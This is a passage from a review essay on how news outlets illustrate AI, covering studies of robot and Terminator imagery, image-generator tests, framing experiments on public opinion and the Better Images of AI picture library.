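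Chen, Zhai and Sun (2024), in *The gendered lens of AI*, collected pictures from stories on AITopics from 2010 to 2022 and kept 28,199 that showed a single face. Their software classed 21,595 of the faces as human and the other 6,604, or 23 per cent, as human-like, which includes robots and cartoon characters. The software made mistakes in 9 per cent of its test cases, so the percentage is rough. A bigger limitation is that only 10,903 of the pictures came from mainstream news outlets, while 8,597 came from technology sites and most of the rest from social media and knowledge-sharing platforms. A technology site covering a new gadget or a research paper may have no person to photograph, whereas a newspaper can usually picture a minister or a chief executive.

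The studies also cover different periods. Zhai and colleagues found that robots became more common up to 2019, while the German share fell after 2019. Both trends could be real if robots peaked around the end of the decade, but nobody has followed the same outlets through the whole period.

### Terminators and catastrophe stories

None of these studies counts Terminator images. The German codebook has separate codes for angels, devils, ancient gods, mice, bulls and labyrinths, but none for film characters. Coders would therefore record both a red-eyed metal skull and a friendly white robot shop assistant as human-like robots. They recorded book covers as literature, whatever the covers showed.

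Indirect evidence suggests that armed Terminators were very rare. The team coded weapons separately, and in its breakdown by type of AI, weapons appear once in each period. This count would miss close-ups of the Terminator's head, which magazines seem to prefer.

Under the codebook, coders were also to treat a film still as part of a cultural debate if the article was about that film, but not if the still merely symbolized another topic. Critics object to the symbolic stills, but the Karlsruhe team did not report how many there were.

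The studies also don't show which pictures accompany stories about catastrophe. The German coders noted whether a picture and its headline raised a risk, but their examples of risk are surveillance, job losses and alienation, and they also counted proposals for regulation. By that definition, the share of pictures with a risk element rose from 26 per cent in 2019 to 39 per cent in 2022/23, while the share with a robot more than halved. More coverage of ordinary risks evidently did not bring more robots, though coverage of catastrophe could be different. The closest category is "AI in general", which covers visions of the future, sweeping claims about "evil AI" and anything else unspecific. Robots made up 11 per cent of the objects in that category in 2022/23, slightly more than in the one for generative AI.

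Krause (2024), in *Robots and Code*, examined selected stories about the risks and dangers of AI in the German quality press between January and September 2024. Krause observes that journalists use pictures of robots, androids and computer code particularly when they describe dangers to society and humanity. The press also often illustrated nanotechnology with futuristic science-fiction pictures, so the habit may have more to do with new and invisible technologies than with AI. Because the case study covers only selected articles, it can't show how often catastrophe stories use such pictures, and the risks and dangers in its scope include much more than extinction. Nadibaidze wrote in August 2024 that nobody had yet analysed images of military AI in depth.

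No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have filled either gap. The existential-risk articles that Allaham and colleagues identified would be a good place to start here too, but someone would need to look up the picture on each one.

The German figures are probably too low for the press as a whole because of the choice of outlets. The researchers left out tabloids after finding few illustrated AI articles in them during an initial look. They also used printed pages, where an article can run without a picture. Online, a story usually needs one for the home page and social media, and a hurried editor may well take the first picture a stock library offers. The study did not cover publications like LADbible, which used Getty pictures of robots in its story about extinction.

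Counting pictures also ignores how prominent each one is. In 2022/23 robots made up only 3 per cent of the objects in *Der Spiegel*'s AI pictures, less than half the average for the six publications, although risk was its most common angle on AI. In 2026 its cover showed the half-human metal skull that HIIG criticised. A content analysis would count that cover as one robot, just like a thumbnail on an inside page, although far more people would have seen it.

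### Why image generators may renew the habit

Programs that generate pictures from a written description, called a prompt, could bring back pictures of robots. *Generative AI models generate AI hype*, a blog post, describes a test of one such program, Stable Diffusion, soon after its developer, Stability AI, released it to the public. The release was in August 2022, according to *A Friendly Face* (2023), a study of stereotypes in generated pictures.

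The testers used four prompts: "artificial intelligence", "artificial intelligence in healthcare", "artificial intelligence in science", and a request for a cover image for a news article about artificial intelligence. They generated 20 pictures for each and left out a few that made no sense. For every prompt, more than 90 per cent of the pictures contained a humanoid. Only one picture in 20 for healthcare, and one in 20 for science, had anything to do with the field named.

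For comparison, the testers searched the stock library Shutterstock for "artificial intelligence" and found humanoids or robots in 11 of the first 20 results. The sample is small, but the gap between these results and the generator's is probably too wide to be chance. It suggests that the generator exaggerated a stereotype already strong in stock pictures. Such pictures were probably in its training data, because programs like it sometimes reproduced the libraries' watermarks. The test counted any humanoid, friendly or menacing, so it doesn't show how many looked like the Terminator.

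When the testers changed the prompt from "artificial intelligence" to "machine learning", the robots disappeared, but most of the results were unusable and full of illegible characters. Prompts that described a scene, such as a doctor looking at a medical scan on a computer, worked better. An editor who knows what the article is about can therefore avoid the robot easily, but one who types in the topic and takes the first result will probably get it.

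The testers worried about a feedback loop, in which newsrooms publish generated robots, developers collect them from the web as training data, and the next generator produces still more. AIhub's *Images of AI between fiction and function* (2025) adds that search engines and news feeds already keep the same stock pictures circulating, and argues that generative AI has intensified this. The loop is plausible, but neither piece measures it, and its strength depends on how many generated pictures newsrooms publish. DW's *The visual AI revolution that isn't yet* found few notable examples, though it lists replacing generic stock photographs as a recurring use. The Karlsruhe figures can't show how many generated pictures were published, because the coders filed a realistic generated picture as a photograph unless they could tell that it was generated.

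The Stable Diffusion test is also more than four years old, a long time for this technology, and nobody seems to have published a similar test of newer generators. In *Pixels of Prejudice*, Elhosary (2026) analysed 1,200 pictures that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 produced from 300 prompts, but studied biases in news imagery in general rather than how the program depicts AI. The *Spiegel* cover was AI-generated, so recent tools can still make something close to a Terminator. It is unclear whether they do so without being asked, since the magazine may have requested that kind of image.

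## What the pictures do to readers, and the effort to replace them

People who object to Terminator imagery assume that it either misleads readers about today's systems or makes a real danger look silly. Most experiments on AI news can't test this, because the researchers changed the words of a story but not the picture. Only one experiment seems to have shown people a Terminator, and the picture on its own made no clear difference.

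### The experiment that used a Terminator

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment run in March 2020 within a survey of 1,936 US adults. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some people also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, which the researchers call a "social progress" frame. Others read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", a "Pandora's box" frame. The rest read both statements or neither.

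The researchers also varied the pictures at random. One group saw none, a second saw an Amazon smart speaker and Apple's Siri logo, and a third saw two real personal robots that were harmless and vaguely human. The last group saw the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of a Marvel film. Everyone then rated their support for developing AI, funding AI research and banning AI, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (strongly against AI) to 4 (strongly for it).

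The pictures made no statistically significant difference on average across all the texts. Each picture group had roughly 450 to 550 people, so the experiment would probably have detected a shift of 0.2 points but could easily have missed one of 0.1.

The combination of words and pictures did affect support. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who read the Pandora's box text and saw the film villains, and highest (2.70) among those who read about social progress and saw the speaker and the Siri logo. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may not have known what to conclude from a picture until they read text with a matching message.

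That gap of about half a point is larger than the pictures' effect. The two groups also read different texts, which accounted for 0.18 points on average. They were also the highest and lowest of 16 groups, and chance alone would typically separate the extremes of 16 groups this size by about 0.3 points. The combined effect was statistically significant, so it is probably real, but it is small.

This result is also the most relevant to news about AI catastrophe, where a Terminator usually appears beside a warning. If the picture made people laugh off the warning, those who saw both should have been fairly relaxed about AI, but they were the least supportive group. This is only weak evidence against the complaint about ridicule, though, because someone can dislike AI without believing that it might kill everyone, and the researchers did not ask how likely people thought that was. They also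 did not ask what people thought AI was or who should be held responsible for it, which other critics say the pictures distort.

### Experiments that changed the words

Bingaman and colleagues built on Lucy Obozintsev's 2018 thesis, *From Skynet to Siri*, which one of them had supervised. Obozintsev first analysed 64 stories from three US newspapers and CNN and, unusually, counted references to fictional AI. Nine stories mentioned fictional AI, and the *Terminator* films came up four times, typically in stories about autonomous weapons. Five of the 21 stories with a Pandora's box frame mentioned fiction (24 per cent), compared with four of the other 43 (9 per cent). This fits the suspicion that journalists turn to films mainly when they write about danger. But the numbers are tiny, and although two coders mostly agreed on which stories had that frame, much of their agreement may have been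 chance.

In Obozintsev's experiment, 176 students read one of four versions of a *New York Times* article on software that recognises emotions. The Pandora's box version warned that insurers might charge more to customers who seemed depressed and that employers might reprimand bored staff, but nothing in the article resembled a killer machine. Obozintsev then measured the students' feelings about AI and their opinions of it, including whether they feared for the existence of the human race. The only significant result was that describing both benefits and dangers made students more hopeful and enthusiastic. Obozintsev ran about thirty tests, so one significant result could easily be due to chance.

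When asked what they thought of when they heard about AI, most of the students described a threat to humanity, whichever version they had read. Their answers included "Robot apocalypse" and "Skynet / The Terminator movies", although they had just read about software that reads faces. If people already associate AI with the film, one more picture of it may add very little. A finding of no effect could therefore mean that the imagery is harmless, or that it had its effect years ago.

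*Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle, 2026) tested six short mock newspaper articles on a sample of about 1,150 people that matched the German workforce in age and gender. The articles presented robots that work alongside people in factories as good or bad for safety, jobs or workers' autonomy, and all carried the same picture. Readers found the negative articles far more frightening, but their opinions of the robots differed little. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the robots' overall value at 60.0 after a positive article and 56.8 after a negative one. The paper also reports that negative articles raised perceived risk, but its printed averages show the opposite, perhaps because higher scores on that scale meant greater safety.

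*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports a second German experiment, on a subject closer to most current AI news. The researchers gave 862 people an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. People trusted AI more when the article stressed progress rather than risk, and when it described the chatbot as precise and objective. Both effects were modest.

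Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the effect of describing AI in human terms, the verbal counterpart of a humanoid robot picture. They made two versions of published articles on language models and recommendation systems, one of which used human-like wording. That version might say that nobody understands how the models "think", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. The 815 American participants answered questions before and after reading, including who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether people could lose control of it. The human-like wording had little or no effect on their answers.

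Of those participants, 97 instead read articles on the catastrophic risks of AI, and their views changed substantially. An explicit argument that AI is dangerous can evidently change people's views in one sitting, while a hint that the machine resembles a person has little effect. Hou and colleagues leave open whether such hints add up over years of reading, which is also how most people encounter Terminator imagery.

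Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, looked for an effect of the films themselves. They surveyed 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons in an experiment they described in Good Authority. Calling the weapons "killer robots" did not increase opposition to them. The researchers also asked half the participants which science-fiction films and series they had seen, to bring these to mind before asking for their views on the weapons. This made no difference overall, but people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed, especially if the questions about films came first.

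The link between viewing and opposition is weak evidence that films change minds, because Carpenter and Young did not show anyone a film or a picture, and heavy viewers may differ from other people in ways unrelated to what they watched. The finding on the label is stronger because the researchers varied the label. In a separate blog post, Carpenter reports that the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" did not change support for a ban either, although it seemed to affect media coverage.

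| Study | What the researchers varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | Words and pictures, including a Terminator | Small effect of words; pictures mattered only in combination with them |
| *From Skynet to Siri* | Words | More positive feelings after a two-sided article, otherwise nothing |
| Brauner and colleagues | Words, with the same picture throughout | Small shifts in opinions of factory robots |
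| Silva Luna and colleagues | Words | Somewhat more trust after a positive article |
| Hou and colleagues | Words | Little or no effect of human-like wording; a substantial one of explicit warnings |
| Good Authority | A label and the order of questions; participants reported which films they had seen | No overall effect; more opposition among heavy viewers of science fiction |

The results on words can't be assumed to hold for pictures. In *A Clearer Picture*, Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues showed people news about war and conflict and found that pictures alone affected opinions more than text alone. The same could be true of news about AI. But a picture of a war shows something that happened, and readers may well discount a film robot when they wouldn't discount a photograph of a casualty.

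### Why surveys can't separate news from films

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain for *Scary Robots*. Of the 622 who described AI in their own words, 156 (25 per cent) mentioned robots. This is the source of the best-known survey result, that a quarter of people in Britain think AI means robots. But those 156 were only about 14 per cent of everyone surveyed, and someone who mentions robots does not necessarily think that all AI is robotic. Only 14 people referred to fiction, two of them to *The Terminator*.

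Even if the quarter were exact, it wouldn't show where people got the idea. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a July 2019 survey that asked people in eight countries how they learned about AI. The most common answer was social media, where news and film clips appear side by side. Television reports came up in 42 per cent of cases and films or television shows in 40 per cent, so many people must have named more than one source. A person who pictures AI as a robot might have got the idea from a film, a news photograph modelled on the film, or a real robot. Editors may also choose robots because readers already recognise them as AI, in which case the public's ideas shape the pictures too.

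Asking about news and fiction separately helps a little. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) did this in a national US survey and found that people who followed technology news were more likely to mention both social progress and Pandora's box when describing AI. But people choose their news, and someone who already has strong hopes or fears about AI is more likely to read about it.

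Interviews better show how people use the film. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them in technical subjects, half before ChatGPT appeared and half in 2024 and 2025. Many thought of the Terminator first when asked to imagine a bad future with AI. They rarely treated the films as predictions when asked separately what they expected to happen, though they thought milder versions of the same problems could be real. They also found good futures much harder to describe than bad ones. The film seems to have given these students a vivid example of what could go wrong without convincing them that it would, which makes the lack of a large effect in the experiments less surprising.

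### Better Images of AI

The main organised attempt to replace the imagery is Better Images of AI, which calls itself a non-profit collaboration. The British non-profit We and AI manages it, and the BBC's research and development department contributed research and pictures and worked on the website. The project opened its free picture library in December 2021. Artists contribute their work under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse it on stated conditions.

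*Better Images of AI* (Dihal and Duarte, 2023) is the project's guide for people who choose or make pictures. Kanta Dihal also worked on *Scary Robots*. The guide draws on four roundtables, where journalists, academics, marketers and other users of pictures discussed what they needed, and four workshops on how to meet those needs. More than 100 experts took part over a year, and a British research council funded the work.

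The guide lists eight things to avoid: science-fiction references such as *The Terminator*, anthropomorphism (making AI look human), white robots, human brains, descending computer code, the colour blue, white men in suits, and versions of Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam* with a robot's hand. The objections vary. Descending code, for instance, alludes to *The Matrix* and means nothing to anyone who misses the allusion, while a white robot associates intelligence with being white.

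In place of these, Dihal and Duarte offer four principles:

- **Honesty:** show what the system can do and nothing more.
- **Humanity:** show the people who make and use AI, and don't show AI as a person.
- **Necessity:** ask whether the story needs a picture of AI at all. An article on AI in farming could show a farm.
- **Specificity:** show the kind of technology or effect that the article is about.

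The library has also grown through commissions. AI4Media, a European research network, paid three artists or teams and invited others to submit work, which produced 14 new pictures about the human labour, power and natural resources behind AI. One series, by the artist Jazmin, shows a young woman wearing a neural network diagram made of braided hair. It refers to bias in AI and to the hidden work, often by women of colour, that goes into building it. Readers would need the caption to understand all of this, and such pictures may suit a feature better than a breaking story.

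### Has it worked?

Dihal and Duarte wrote in 2023 that the project didn't have enough money to meet demand for new pictures and advice, especially for pictures from the global South. People clearly want an alternative, but interest from professionals doesn't show how often newspapers print the library's pictures. Measuring that would require tracing the pictures through published stories.

The fall in the share of robot pictures in German papers is not good evidence of the project's influence, because a similar change began elsewhere before its library existed. Michalska (2022), in *From Humanoid to Human*, an article for the stock library Getty Images, reports that by 2021 technology brands had largely replaced the humanoids of 2016 with streams of data, glowing brains and circuit boards, which are also on the guide's list. Nearly eight in ten pictures were futuristic and mainly blue, and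 most had no people in them.

It is also uncertain whether better pictures would change what readers believe. The roundtables and workshops could show what people who work with pictures want, but not how the public reacts. In a short statement of its aims, Better Images of AI (2023) says only that the usual images "potentially sow fear", but the guide states as fact that they create fear. The closest test is the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, which used a picture of a smart speaker, the sort of ordinary, existing technology that the guide favours. On its own, that picture changed support for AI no more than the Terminator did. However, the project mainly aims to help people understand AI rather than support it, and the experiment didn't measure understanding.

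There is still a good case for the library even if it has no effect on opinion. A picture of a robot misrepresents a story about a chatbot, and a newspaper should prefer a picture that fits.

### Illustrating a danger that doesn't exist yet

Suppose an editor needs a picture for a story about the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. The usual choices are a white robot or a metal skull with red eyes. The guide's principle of necessity suggests that the picture needn't show AI, because the news is that a group of well-known people signed a statement. A photograph of one of them, such as Geoffrey Hinton, would do. If the editor wants to show the technology, they could follow the principle of specificity by using a photograph of the data centre where a company trains the large models that prompted the warning, and the principle of humanity by choosing one with engineers in it.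 A photograph of a row of chief executives might conflict with the guide's objection to white men in suits, but it would at least show people in the story.

None of these pictures shows the danger itself. The principle of honesty more or less guarantees this, because the guide allows only pictures of what present systems can do, and the signatories are worried about what future ones might do. I don't think this is much of a loss.

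No photograph can show an event that hasn't happened, but a photograph of a data centre at least shows readers what the argument is about. The Los Angeles television station that ran the "Skynet Day" article with a news photograph about OpenAI was already using a workable alternative to Terminator imagery. A photograph of an office or a server hall might make an alarming claim look routine, but none of the experiments tested that.

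The guide's reasoning is harder to accept than its pictures. Dihal and Duarte warn against extrapolating into "an unlikely future" and describe fears of imminent superintelligence as unrealistic. The signatories dispute that this future is unlikely, so in making a rule about honest pictures, Dihal and Duarte also take a side on the forecast. They write that AI technologies are "highly specialised", which is a poor description of chatbots that answer questions on almost any subject. An editor who disagrees with them on both points can still use the photograph of the data centre, because it is accurate whether or not the signatories' warning turns out to be right.
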